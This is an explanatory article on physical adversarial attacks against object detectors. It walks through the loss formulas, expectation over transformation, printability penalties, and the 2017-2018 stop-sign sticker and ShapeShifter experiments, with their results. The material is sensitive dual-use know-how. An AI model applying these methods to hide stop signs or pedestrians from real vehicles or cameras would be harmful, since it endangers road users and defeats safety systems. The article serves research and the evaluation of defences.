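# Physical adversarial attacks on object detectors: hiding real objects and creating false ones

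## What a detector reports, and what it means to hide or create an object

An object detector takes in a picture and returns a list of rectangles, each with a label (such as "stop sign" or "person") and a score. Driving systems use detectors to find pedestrians and road signs, and surveillance systems use them to find people. A physical adversarial attack is a pattern that somebody prints, wears, paints or projects to make the detector misread what is in front of its camera. The attack can hide a real object by lowering its score until the detector leaves it off the list. It can also create a false object by raising a score where there is nothing until the detector adds an object to the list.

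Most early work on adversarial examples concentrated on image classification, a simpler task than object detection. A classifier gives one label to a whole image, on the assumption that it contains something to label. A detector must also determine whether an object is present and where it is, and it does this many times for each image.

### From an image to a list of boxes

*YOLO9000* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2016) introduced YOLO v2 ("You Only Look Once"), a detector that several early attacks targeted. The network shrinks the image by a factor of 32 in each direction, so an input of 608 by 608 pixels becomes a grid of 19 by 19 cells. At each cell it proposes five boxes. Each box starts from one of five standard shapes, called priors or anchors, which Redmon and Farhadi obtained by clustering the boxes in their training data. The network then adjusts the box's position, width and height. It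 therefore produces 19 × 19 × 5 = 1,805 candidate boxes for every image of this size, whatever the image shows.

For each candidate, the common 80-class version outputs 85 numbers. Four give the position and size of the box, one is the *objectness*, which scores whether the box contains any object, and the other 80 are class probabilities. Redmon and Farhadi trained the objectness to predict the probability of an object multiplied by the *intersection over union* (IoU) of the box and that object. IoU is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. It is stricter than it sounds, since two equal squares offset sideways by half their width have an IoU of only one third. The class probabilities are conditional, so the one for stop signs is the probability of a stop sign given that the box contains an object.

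The *detection confidence* of candidate $i$ for class $y$ is the product of the two:

$$c_i(y) = o_i \cdot p_i(y)$$

where $o_i$ is the objectness and $p_i(y)$ the class probability. Two filters then cut 1,805 candidates down to a handful. The first is the *detection threshold*: the detector discards every box whose confidence falls below a fixed value. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, give the default for YOLO v2 as 0.25, though they set it to 0.1 in their own experiments. The other detector in their study came with a default of 0.8. Nothing in the theory of detection fixes this number, and whoever deploys the system can change it.

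The second filter is *non-maximum suppression* (NMS). Many candidate boxes usually overlap the same object, so without this filter the detector would report one stop sign a dozen times. NMS keeps the box with the highest confidence and deletes the others that overlap it strongly, as measured by IoU.

A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN first runs a region proposal network, which scores candidate boxes for objectness alone, and then passes the promising regions to a second network that classifies them. If an attacker suppresses a region's objectness score in the first stage, the second network never receives that region. Some newer detectors, such as DETR (2020), don't use NMS. DETR outputs a fixed number of predictions and is trained to give each object exactly one of them. It still reports only the predictions that score above a threshold.

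To grade a detector, researchers compare its detections with hand-drawn boxes. Under the usual convention, set out in *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021), a detection is a true positive if its label is right and its IoU with the hand-drawn box exceeds a chosen value. Any other reported box is a false positive. A real object that no true positive covers is a false negative.

### The two attacks as conditions on scores

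*Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) uses the terms *hiding attack* and *appearing attack*. Other researchers call a hiding attack a "disappearance", "vanishing" or "evasion" attack, and an appearing attack a "creation" attack. A hiding attack causes a false negative, and an appearing attack causes a false positive.

Both come down to inequalities. Let $\tau$ be the threshold and let $M$ be the set of candidates that match the real object, meaning that they overlap it well enough to count as finding it. A hiding attack on an object of class $y$ succeeds when

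$$\max_{i \in M} c_i(y) < \tau$$

so that every matching candidate has fallen below the threshold. An appearing attack succeeds when at least one candidate, at a place where there is no object of class $y$, has $c_i(y) > \tau$.

To illustrate the first condition with hypothetical numbers, suppose three candidates all overlap a stop sign and the threshold is 0.25.

| Candidate | Bare sign | Pattern A | Pattern B |
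|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| What the detector reports | a stop sign, at 0.81 | a stop sign, at 0.52 | nothing |

On the bare sign, all three candidates pass the threshold, and NMS keeps the first and deletes the others. Pattern A defeats the best candidate, but NMS then keeps the second, so the detector still reports the sign. Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, give this as the reason detectors are harder to fool than classifiers: hundreds or thousands of priors may overlap one object, and the attack has to defeat all of them together. Pattern B defeats all three candidates, but only narrowly. With the threshold at 0.1, the detector would report the sign again, with a score of 0.24. Whether a pattern succeeds therefore depends on a setting the attacker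 does not control, which matters when comparing published success rates.

On a bare wall, every candidate might have a stop-sign confidence of 0.05 or less. In an appearing attack, a sticker that raises just one of them to 0.26 makes the detector report a stop sign, whereas a hiding attack has to suppress every candidate that would report the object. Appearing attacks are not necessarily easier, though, because the sticker has to supply all the evidence for a sign, starting from a score near zero, while a hiding pattern only has to disrupt evidence that is already there.

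Because confidence is the product of objectness and class probability, an attacker can lower it by reducing either one. If the class probability for "stop sign" falls while the objectness stays high, the probability may move to another class, and the detector still draws a box but with the wrong label. If the objectness falls, the box disappears for every class. Xiang and Mittal argue that a missing box is worse than a wrong label, because a self-driving car that mistakes another car for a pedestrian will still brake, while one that detects nothing will not. They acknowledge that traffic signs are an exception, because the correct response to a sign depends on its label.

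### The optimisation behind nearly all of these patterns

Nobody designs such patterns by eye. An attacker computes them, by a procedure that has changed little since Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, used it to hide people behind a printed card. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) describes most later pipelines, its own included, as similar to theirs. The usual product is an *adversarial patch*, a bounded region whose pixels the attacker may set freely while the rest of the scene stays as it is. With $x$ for a photograph, $\delta$ for the pattern and $t$ for a random transformation of it, the patched image is

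$$x' = (1 - m_t) \odot x + m_t \odot t(\delta)$$

The mask $m_t$ is 1 where the transformed pattern lies and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. For a hiding attack, the loop runs as follows.

1. Take a batch of photographs that contain the object, and locate it in each. Thys and colleagues let the target detector itself do this, so they needed no hand-drawn boxes.
2. Draw a random transformation for each photograph. Theirs rotated the patch by up to 20 degrees either way, changed its size, brightness and contrast, and added noise.
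3. Paste the transformed pattern onto the object.
4. Run the detector on the result and compute a loss from its scores.
5. Work out how the loss would change with each pixel of the pattern, and move every pixel a small step in the direction that lowers it. Then return to the first step with new photographs.

This uses the same method as training a neural network, except that the network's weights stay fixed and only the pattern changes. Every operation between the pattern and the loss has to be differentiable so that backpropagation can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pattern's pixels.

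The natural loss for hiding an object is the left-hand side of the condition above, the highest confidence for the class among all candidates. Once the optimiser has pushed the top candidate's score below the next one, the gradient acts on that next candidate instead. An appearing attack reverses the sign of the loss and pastes the pattern into scenes that lack the object. The losses that Eykholt and colleagues wrote in 2018 for their physical attacks on YOLO v2 are variations on this, and later papers differ mainly in which scores they sum or take the maximum of.

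The outcome is a single pattern that works on many images. Wu and colleagues, for instance, trained patches of 250 by 150 pixels on 10,000 photographs of people, and tested them on people who were not in that set. Written out in full, with $f$ for the detector and $J$ for the loss on its scores, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t}\big[J(f(x'))\big] + \alpha\, L_{\text{nps}}(\delta) + \beta\, L_{\text{tv}}(\delta)$$

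The average over $t$ and the two added penalties are there because the pattern has to leave the computer.

### Expectation over transformation

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced the averaging under the name *expectation over transformation* (EOT). Adversarial images up to then tended to fail after a small rotation or a change of light, because the optimiser had fitted them to one exact arrangement of pixels. The remedy was to put the disturbances inside the optimisation. In its original form, for a classifier and a target class $y^*$, EOT solves

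$$\max_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y^* \mid t(x'))\big] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[d(t(x'), t(x))\big]$$

where $T$ is a chosen distribution of transformations and $d$ measures how different the altered object looks from the original. Patch attacks generally drop the $d$ term, since a patch need not be invisible. Nobody can compute the expectation exactly, so the attacker samples fresh transformations at every gradient step and averages over those.

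Suppose that with one hiding pattern, a detector's confidence in a person is 0.05 seen head-on and 0.60 seen from 20 degrees to the side, while with another pattern it is 0.20 in both views. Optimising for the frontal view alone would select the first pattern. Optimising for the average over both views would select the second, which averages 0.20 rather than 0.325 and stays under a threshold of 0.25 in both views. However, a pattern with a low mean loss can still fail badly at a few angles.

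Athalye and colleagues tested the method on real objects. They 3D-printed a turtle with a texture designed to make a classifier label it a rifle, then photographed it 100 times from many viewpoints. The classifier labeled it a rifle in 82 photographs, a turtle in 2, and something else in the other 16. A baseball designed to be labeled an espresso was labeled that way in 59 of 100 photographs. These tests used a classifier, so they did not address the problem of many overlapping candidates, but almost every physical attack on detectors has borrowed the method.

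EOT does not guarantee that a patch will work under conditions outside the distribution $T$, so a patch trained on rotations of up to 20 degrees may well fail at 50. A wider range of transformations also requires a larger change to the object, and beyond some point no pattern works.

### Printable colours and smooth patterns

A screen can show colours that a printer cannot lay down. Left alone, the optimiser will use them, and the paper will come out with something else. The *non-printability score* adds a cost for this. Thys and colleagues write it in the form that has become usual:

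$$L_{\text{nps}}(\delta) = \sum_{p \in \delta} \min_{c \in C} |p - c|$$

The non-printability score adds up the distance from each pixel $p$ of the pattern to the nearest colour in a set $C$ of printable colours. It is zero if the printer can reproduce every pixel. The first version, made for printed spectacle frames that fooled face recognition, multiplied each pixel's distances to all the printable colours instead of taking the smallest.

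How useful the penalty is depends on where $C$ comes from. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, observe that papers typically use a generic colour set instead of measuring the printer. They printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours and restricted the optimiser to the scanned colours. In simulation, this restriction strengthened the attack on three of six models that label images pixel by pixel and weakened it on two of four detectors, so the direction of the effect depends on the target.

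A printer also reproduces colours within its range inaccurately. The non-printability score doesn't account for these errors, and Athalye and colleagues handled them by including random shifts of each colour channel among the transformations in EOT.

*Total variation* penalises differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$L_{\text{tv}}(\delta) = \sum_{i,j} \sqrt{(\delta_{i,j} - \delta_{i+1,j})^2 + (\delta_{i,j} - \delta_{i,j+1})^2}$$

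Total variation is zero for a plain grey card and very high for a fine black-and-white chequerboard. Patches are penalised for high total variation because, from far away, each camera pixel averages several pixels of the pattern, which turns fine speckle into a uniform blur. Shrestha and colleagues consider a patch 2 metres wide with 256 pixels across, in an aerial image where each camera pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground. The whole patch is then about 36 camera pixels wide, with about seven pattern pixels across each one, so detail finer than a camera pixel has no useful effect. Eykholt and colleagues saw the same problem at street level, where their first perturbations came out pixelated and lost their effect with distance. Adding a total variation penalty extended the range.

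The three devices contribute unequally. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) placed fixed patches in 3D reconstructions of real scenes and rendered them from many positions. Transformations that model viewing geometry widened the range of positions from which an attack worked. The non-printability score and total variation mainly affected printability and smoothness.

### White-box and transfer attacks

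The gradient step requires the detector's architecture and weights. A *white-box* attack uses those of its actual target. An attacker who cannot get them commonly uses a *transfer* attack instead, optimising the pattern on an available detector and then trying it on the target, hoping that the two share weaknesses. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 94 attacks, classifies transfer attacks as "grey-box" and reserves "black-box" for attacks in which the attacker queries the target and learns from its outputs. Many papers call transfer attacks black-box too.

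Wu and colleagues measured the difference for patches pasted digitally over people, using *average precision* (AP). Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. AP averages precision over the whole range of recall, so it does not depend on any one threshold. A lower AP means a more effective hiding attack. R50-FPN in the table is a version of Faster R-CNN.

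| Patch | AP of YOLOv2 (%) | AP of YOLOv3 (%) | AP of R50-FPN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | 81.6 | 82.2 |
| Plain grey | 48.0 | 65.6 | 50.0 |
| Optimised on YOLOv2 | 10.7 | 18.1 | 21.5 |
| Optimised on YOLOv3 | 20.0 | 17.8 | 31.5 |
| Optimised on R50-FPN | 22.6 | 40.2 | 23.5 |

The grey row is the control patch, a blank card that covers part of the person and lowers YOLOv2's score by 15.6 points. The optimised pattern lowers it by a further 37.3 points, and only this further drop is due to the attack.

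Patches transfer unevenly between detectors. The R50-FPN patch leaves YOLOv3 at 40.2, a much weaker effect than the 17.8 from YOLOv3's own patch. But the YOLOv2 patch hurts R50-FPN slightly more than the patch made for it. An attacker can therefore sometimes do more damage than a white-box attack achieved, because the optimiser sometimes finds a mediocre pattern. To improve transfer, attackers often add up the losses of several detectors and optimise against all of them at once. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) does this with two source detectors and finds substantial damage to others not used in the optimisation.

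### What "physical" demands

A physical attacker changes only the scene, whereas a digital attacker edits the image file and so needs access to the camera or the computer behind it. The physical attacker's pattern must still work after being printed on paper or cloth, lit by daylight, and captured through a lens and sensor, wherever the camera is, and the camera is usually moving. Zhao and colleagues stress that fooling one frame of a video is of little use, and that a practical attack has to work in most frames as distance, angle and background change. The *attack success rate*, the share of trials with the intended effect, therefore means little without knowing whether a trial is a frame, a photograph or a whole drive, and which threshold was used.

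Distance alone can undo much of a patch's effect. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested 30 printed patches with a phone camera, and the detector's AP rose from 60% at close range to 85% at nine metres.

Researchers use the word "physical" loosely. Wu and colleagues remarked in 2019 that the physical attacks proposed so far were "frequently confined to digital simulations", and Shrestha and colleagues say much the same in 2026 of patches meant for aerial cameras. The word covers three quite different tests. In the weakest, the researcher pastes the patch into image files with random transformations, without printing anything. In the second, the researcher prints a photograph that already contains the patch and photographs the print, which tests colour and camera noise but not a real object in real light. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against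 Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* includes both a test of this kind and one with patches in real scenes. In the full test, the researcher puts the printed pattern on or near the real object and films it. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) used paper patches on and around parked and moving cars, filmed from about 40 and 60 metres up in sun and shade.

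Simulation can be a useful guide. Yuan and Zhang compared digitally pasted patches with matching photographs of printed ones in seven real scenes, and the overall success rates agreed to 93.5%. The errors were concentrated in close views from a steep angle, where pasted patches had high success rates but printed ones almost never worked, because a pasted patch can still face the camera when a real sheet of paper has turned away.

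A failed physical test can be just as hard to interpret. Shrestha and colleagues' decals had a success rate of 0.121 in simulation, but the printed versions had no detectable effect on the target models. The physical test was so small that the true rate could have been as high as 0.133, so we can't tell from it whether the simulated rate holds for printed decals.

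## The 2018 stop-sign stickers

In 2017, researchers disagreed about whether a printed pattern could fool an object detector. Printed patterns had already fooled classifiers, but the first ones tried on detectors had little effect. Within a year, three groups had hidden stop signs from a detector on video, and one of them had also made a detector report nonexistent stop signs on an office wall.

### The dispute of 2017

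In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues tested the idea on YOLO in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*. They cropped 100 photographs to the stop sign, altered each by three standard methods until YOLO missed nearly all of them, printed the results on A4 paper and photographed the prints. From 1.5 metres, YOLO detected 28% of the unaltered signs and 27% of those altered by one iterative method. They concluded that distance ruins the pattern, and that a car taking a majority vote over many frames would still recognise the sign.

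Their results support a weaker conclusion. At 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 65% of the unaltered prints but only 29% of the altered ones, so the attack worked at close range. At 1.5 metres, it missed most of the unaltered prints too, so there were few detections for an attack to prevent. The attack was also crude. It pushed every number in YOLO's output towards zero, including the box positions, and Lu and colleagues acknowledged that much of this effort went into outputs unrelated to the stop sign. They also fitted each pattern to a single photograph, so the optimisation did not account for other distances.

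Athalye (2017) replied the following week in *Robust adversarial inputs*. An ordinary adversarial image of a cat stopped working when enlarged by 0.2%, but one optimised over random changes of scale and angle kept working. This method is called expectation over transformation. The target was again a classifier.

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A classifier then labeled it "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 of their test photographs and in 84.8% of the frames they sampled from video filmed from a moving car. But they had to crop every image by hand first, because a classifier needs a picture that is mostly sign.

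The dispute centred on the hand-cropping. In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the same images and videos without cropping (*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*). Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues argued that a tight crop, resized to a standard 32 by 32 pixels, removes most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector's own boxes fit loosely, so the pattern's position inside the box varies, and the detector also uses the sign's surroundings. They wrote of patterns that could withstand all this, "There is currently no evidence that such patterns exist."

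A test by Eykholt and colleagues partly supports the point about loose boxes. When they replaced the careful crops with random ones, the share of images that got the intended wrong label fell from 100% to 70% on one classifier and from 80% to 60% on another. However, 90% of images on the first classifier and 100% on the second still got some wrong label.

Two months later, three of the four sceptics built a sign that did fool a detector. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, changed the loss, the training images and the size of the perturbation. Instead of pushing all outputs to zero, they lowered only the stop-sign scores of Faster R-CNN, the detector they were attacking:

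$$\Phi(\mathcal{T}) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \operatorname*{mean}_{b \in B_i} \phi_s(b)$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the pattern on the sign, $B_i$ the set of stop-sign boxes in frame $i$, and $\phi_s(b)$ the stop-sign score of box $b$. (Their printed formula has a maximum instead of the mean, but they write that they minimised the mean, which worked slightly better.) They took five frames from each of 12 videos filmed while approaching a stop sign, marked the sign's eight corners in each frame by hand, and used the corners to map one shared pattern onto every view. At each step they changed every pixel by one brightness level, because the optimisation stalled with larger steps, and they needed hundreds or thousands of steps.

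All three patterns worked when pasted into videos, but only the most extreme one worked at all reliably as a printed sign. The table adds up the printed sign's results at far, medium and near range.

| Background and version of the sign | Attacked sign found by Faster R-CNN | Clean sign found |
|---|---|---|
| Trees, dark | 12 of 42 frames | 42 of 42 |
| Trees, bright | 1 of 35 | 29 of 35 |
| Sky, dark | 43 of 67 | 60 of 67 |
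| Sky, bright | 22 of 65 | 20 of 61 |

The effect is large against trees. Lu, Sibai and Fabry suspected that poor contrast with the trees had helped the attack, but the detector found nearly all the clean signs there, so the background alone cannot explain the effect. In the last row, the detector missed the attacked sign in two thirds of the frames, but it missed the clean sign just as often. The clean signs were 20 inches across and the attacked signs 30, which made the clean signs harder to find, so the comparison may understate the attack's effect.

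In the same month, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put two stickers on a real stop sign and showed that YOLO v2 detected the sign only when the camera was close. They used the default detection threshold of 25% and promised to publish the algorithm later than this paper, *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers*.

### Adapting a classifier attack to a detector

The algorithm appeared in their 2018 paper on YOLO v2. It extends the one behind their classifier attack, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), which solves

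$$\min_{\delta}\; \lambda \lVert M \cdot \delta \rVert_p + L_{\text{nps}} + \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\big[J(f(x_i + T_i(M \cdot \delta)),\, y^*)\big]$$

The mask $M$ confines the perturbation $\delta$ to the sign, or to two rectangles on it. The first term is a norm that keeps the perturbation small, and the second is the non-printability score. The third is the classification loss for the attacker's chosen label $y^*$, averaged over photographs $x_i$ of the sign. The function $T_i$ rotates and scales the perturbation to match the sign in each photograph.

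Eykholt and colleagues found that perturbations made without further changes to the method failed as soon as the sign moved from its original position in the image. In a classifier's training photographs, the object almost always sits in the middle and fills most of the frame. In a detector's input, the sign moves across the frame and grows as the car approaches, so a hiding pattern has to work in every grid cell the sign passes through.

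The paper offers two explanations for the failure: different cells involve different network weights, and a detector uses the context around the sign. The first does not fit YOLO v2 well, because YOLO v2 applies the same filters at every cell. Even so, a shift of a few pixels changes how the pattern lines up with the 32-pixel grid, and any shift changes what surrounds the sign.

To remedy this, they placed the sign at a random position and rotated it by a random angle in every round of the optimisation. The rotation is in the plane of the image, like turning a steering wheel. In the classifier attack, they had used real photographs to capture changes of viewpoint, and had to align the perturbation to the sign in each one. Alignment is easy with synthetic changes because the program applies the same transformation to both the sign and the perturbation.

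They also replaced the norm with total variation, calculated as the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A norm treats each pixel separately, so a perturbation of +0.5 everywhere has the same norm as one that alternates between +0.5 and −0.5 from pixel to pixel. Total variation penalises the second far more heavily. However, a norm penalises strong colours, whereas total variation penalises a large flat block of colour only at its edges, so nothing in the new objective keeps the stickers faint.

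### The hiding loss

The remaining change was to the loss itself. The classification loss compares one list of class probabilities with a target label, and a detector has 1,805 such lists. For hiding, Eykholt and colleagues used the natural loss described earlier, the highest stop-sign probability among all candidates:

$$J_d = \max_{k} P_k(y)$$

Here $k$ runs over the five boxes in each of the 19 × 19 grid cells, and $P_k(y)$ is the probability of class $y$ (a stop sign) in box $k$. This loss replaces $J$ in the RP2 objective, and total variation replaces the norm.

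The definition doesn't specify whether $P_k(y)$ is the class probability alone or its product with the objectness. Driving either one low enough would hide the sign, because the product can never exceed the class probability. But using the class probability alone could make the attack less efficient, because the maximum could fall on a box with almost no objectness. The optimiser would then use its steps to lower the score of a box that the detector would have discarded anyway.

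### The creation loss, and an error in the printed formula

For the appearing attack, which they call a creation attack, Eykholt and colleagues describe a loss with two stages. The optimiser first raises a box's objectness, which they call box confidence, to 0.2. It then stops working on the objectness and raises the probability of a stop sign. In the notation used earlier, with $o_i$ for objectness and $p_i(y)$ for class probability, the formula Eykholt and colleagues printed is

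$$J_c = \text{object} + (1 - \text{object}) \cdot p_i(y), \qquad \text{object} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } o_i > 0.2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This does not match the description. While the objectness is below 0.2, "object" is 0 and the loss equals the class probability, so the optimiser works on the class when it should be working on the objectness. Once the objectness passes 0.2, "object" is 1 and the loss is exactly 1 whatever the class probability. A constant has no gradient, so the optimisation stops there. The objectness itself appears only inside a yes-or-no test, which has no useful gradient either. A formula that does what the text describes, to be maximised, is

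$$J_c = (1 - \text{object}) \cdot o_i + \text{object} \cdot \big(1 + p_i(y)\big)$$

The added 1 ensures that the value rises when a box moves from the first stage to the second. The table compares the two formulas on three hypothetical boxes, with a detection threshold of 0.1.

| Objectness | Class probability | Detection confidence | Printed formula | Formula matching the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
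| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.015, not reported | 0.30, raises the class probability | 0.05, raises the objectness |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.025, not reported | 1, no gradient | 1.10, raises the class probability |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.15, reported | 1, no gradient | 1.60, raises the class probability |

With the printed formula, the box in the first row could reach a class probability of 1 and still have a confidence of only 0.05. The stickers worked, so the mistake is probably in the printed formula, not the code. Neither version specifies which of the 1,805 boxes to use. The program pasted the sticker at a random place in each scene, and a natural choice would be the best box near it.

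The 0.2 figure depends on the detection threshold. Eykholt and colleagues set this threshold to 0.1, so a box with an objectness just above 0.2 needs a class probability of about 50% to be reported. At YOLO v2's default of 0.25, the detector would discard a box with an objectness of 0.2 even if its class probability were 100%. An attacker would therefore have to run the first stage longer.

### The videos and their counts

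Eykholt and colleagues tested two kinds of hiding pattern. One was a poster, a full-size printed stop sign laid over a real one, with the perturbation allowed anywhere on its surface. The other was a pair of rectangular stickers at the top and bottom of a real sign. They started filming 30 feet (9 metres) away, moved towards the sign, and stopped when it was completely out of frame. They optimised the patterns on YOLO v2 and ran the videos through Faster R-CNN to test whether the patterns transferred. The table gives the frames in which each detector reported no stop sign.

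| Detector and setting | Poster | Stickers |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, indoors | 202 of 236 (85.6%) | 210 of 247 (85.0%) |
| YOLO v2, outdoors | 156 of 215 (72.5%) | 146 of 230 (63.5%) |
| Faster R-CNN, indoors | 189 of 220 (85.9%) | 146 of 248 (58.9%) |
| Faster R-CNN, outdoors | 84 of 209 (40.2%) | 47 of 249 (18.9%) |

The detection threshold was 0.1 for YOLO v2, instead of its default of 0.25, and 0.8 for Faster R-CNN. A stop sign that Faster R-CNN scored at 0.75 therefore counted as hidden, even though a score of 0.15 from YOLO v2 counted as a detection. Because of this difference, the nearly equal figures for the poster indoors, 85.6% and 85.9%, do not show that it worked as well on Faster R-CNN as on YOLO v2, its intended target.

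The low threshold makes the hiding results for YOLO v2 conservative. Raising it to the default could only remove boxes, so the share of frames with no detected stop sign would stay the same or grow. To create false detections, Eykholt and colleagues put several copies of a sticker on a cupboard and an office wall and filmed from within 10 feet (3 metres). YOLO v2 falsely detected stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video, but that share would stay the same or fall at the default threshold. The researchers call these results preliminary. The success rate varied with the sticker's size, its surroundings and the camera's movement, probably because they had used fewer transformations in the optimisation than for hiding.

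For the hiding test, Eykholt and colleagues give no control count from an unmodified sign filmed in the same way, so readers cannot subtract the frames in which the detector would have missed the sign anyway. This matters most for Faster R-CNN, because its 80% threshold makes ordinary misses more likely, and such misses could account for a good part of the 18.9% outdoor sticker result. The frame totals also differ between the two detectors, although both supposedly received the same videos, but the largest gap is 19 frames, too few to change the overall findings. Each total comes from only a few seconds of film, in which neighbouring frames are almost identical, so 230 frames provide much less information than 230 separate trials.

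The stickers failed most often at the end of the approach, where YOLO v2 found the sign in many frames as soon as one of the stickers began to leave the picture. The poster did not have this problem, since some of its pattern was always visible. Detecting the sign so late would not give a car time to brake. But the videos began only 9 metres from the sign, and a car at 30 miles an hour needs about 13 metres to stop even under hard braking. They therefore do not show whether YOLO v2 would have found the sign from the distance at which a driver has to react. Attacks published in 2019 extended the range to 25 metres. Eykholt and colleagues expected their patterns to fail from far away or in poor light, when a camera can make out only the sign's shape, colour and lettering.

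Eykholt and colleagues tested a detector on its own. They left open whether the stickers would fool a complete driving system, which combines detections over time before the car acts. Other researchers later tried the stickers on production cars.

### ShapeShifter

Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) attacked Faster R-CNN directly in *ShapeShifter*, published three months before the details of the sticker method. They thought Lu, Sibai and Fabry's sign was hard even for a person to see against the trees. To keep their own sign readable, they left the white lettering alone and changed only the red part.

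Their attack is aimed at the second stage of Faster R-CNN, which classifies the regions that the first stage proposes. With $r_1, \dots, r_m$ for the proposed regions, $L(F(r_i), y')$ for the classification loss of region $i$ with respect to a target class $y'$, and $x_o$ for an ordinary stop sign, it solves

$$\min_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t}\left[\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} L(F(r_i), y')\right] + c\, \lVert \tanh(x') - x_o \rVert_2^2$$

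The expectation is over background images $x$ and random transformations $t$. The function $\tanh$ keeps the pixel values within range, and the constant $c$ sets how closely the result must resemble a normal sign. Faster R-CNN uses non-maximum suppression to discard many overlapping region proposals, and the attacker cannot differentiate through this operation. Chen and colleagues therefore ran the first stage once per optimization step, treated the surviving regions as fixed, and computed gradients only through the second stage.

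This loss averages over the regions, whereas Eykholt and colleagues took the maximum. If 99 regions out of 100 have the wrong label and one is still labelled "stop sign", the average is already low, but the detector will report the sign. The maximum depends only on that one region. However, an average gives the optimiser a gradient from every region at once, and Lu, Sibai and Fabry had found it slightly better in practice.

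Chen and colleagues made one sign to pass for a person, one to pass for a sports ball, and one with no particular target. They photographed each indoors from 15 positions, at distances from 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) and angles from 0 to 60 degrees. They took the 45- and 60-degree photographs only from 5 feet away, and every photograph from beyond 20 feet straight on. The detector labelled the "person" sign as a person in 13 photographs (87%), and in 14 (93%) it either gave a top label other than stop sign or detected nothing. All three signs failed at 60 degrees, an angle the optimisation's transformations had not covered. A fainter version of the "person" sign, made with a higher $c$, succeeded in only 2 of 15 photographs.

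Chen and colleagues set the threshold at 30% instead of the default 50% to make the test stricter. The lower threshold does make hiding a stop sign harder, because it lets more stop-sign boxes through, but it also makes a false "person" easier to produce. Four of the 13 successes had scores between 41% and 49%, so at the default threshold the success rate would drop from 87% to 60%. A detector can also report a person and a stop sign at the same place, which Chen and colleagues counted as a success if "person" had the higher score. Faster R-CNN reported a stop sign at 30% or more in 3 of the 15 photographs, so the sign succeeded as a hiding attack in 80% of them.

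For the drive-by test, the researchers put each printed sign next to a real one in a parking lot and drove towards the pair from about 200 feet (60 metres) away at 5 to 15 miles an hour. The real sign served as a control, and Faster R-CNN detected it in every frame.

| Sign | Frames | Reported as a stop sign | Reported as the target class | Reported as something else | Not reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
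| "Person" | 405 | 1 | 190 | 0 | 214 |
| "Sports ball" | 445 | 0 | 161 | 0 | 284 |
| No target | 367 | 0 | none set | 6 (bird) | 361 |

The detector also labelled one of the 161 frames as an apple. Indoors, it had missed the "person" sign in only one of 15 photographs. From the car, it missed the sign in more than half of the frames, although the loss was designed to change the label, not to remove the box. The control shows that distance and light were not enough to cause this. The result is therefore much stronger evidence of hiding than the counts for YOLO v2, which had no control. However, the patterns are more conspicuous, since each covers the whole red surface of a sign, and the attack was white-box.

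Chen and colleagues' signs transferred poorly to other detectors. They ran the 15 indoor photographs of each sign through other detectors and list results for seven, which found a stop sign in 12 to 15 of the photographs of the sign with no target. The "person" sign did better against some of them. One detector found a stop sign in only 1 photograph and another in 2, but four others found one in 11 or more. The YOLO v2 poster seems to transfer more easily, since Faster R-CNN missed the stop sign in 85.9% of indoor frames, but the results are not directly comparable because that figure uses a detection threshold of 80%, while Chen and colleagues counted every detection above 30%.

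### Simpler ways to hide a sign

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) questions whether anybody would bother with such patterns. It discusses stickers made for classifiers, but the objection applies equally to detectors. An attacker could put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign, or knock it down, with less effort and expertise. Signs also blow over in the wind, and some junctions that should have one don't. A car that is safe in those cases must already be able to cope with a stop sign it cannot see.

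The argument is strong against hiding attacks on signs, but it overlooks how long stickers could go unremoved. People can still read a stop sign with two coloured rectangles on it, so it could stay up for weeks, whereas a driver notices a bag over the sign and may report it. Whether that advantage is worth the effort to an attacker depends on how much a particular car relies on seeing the sign.

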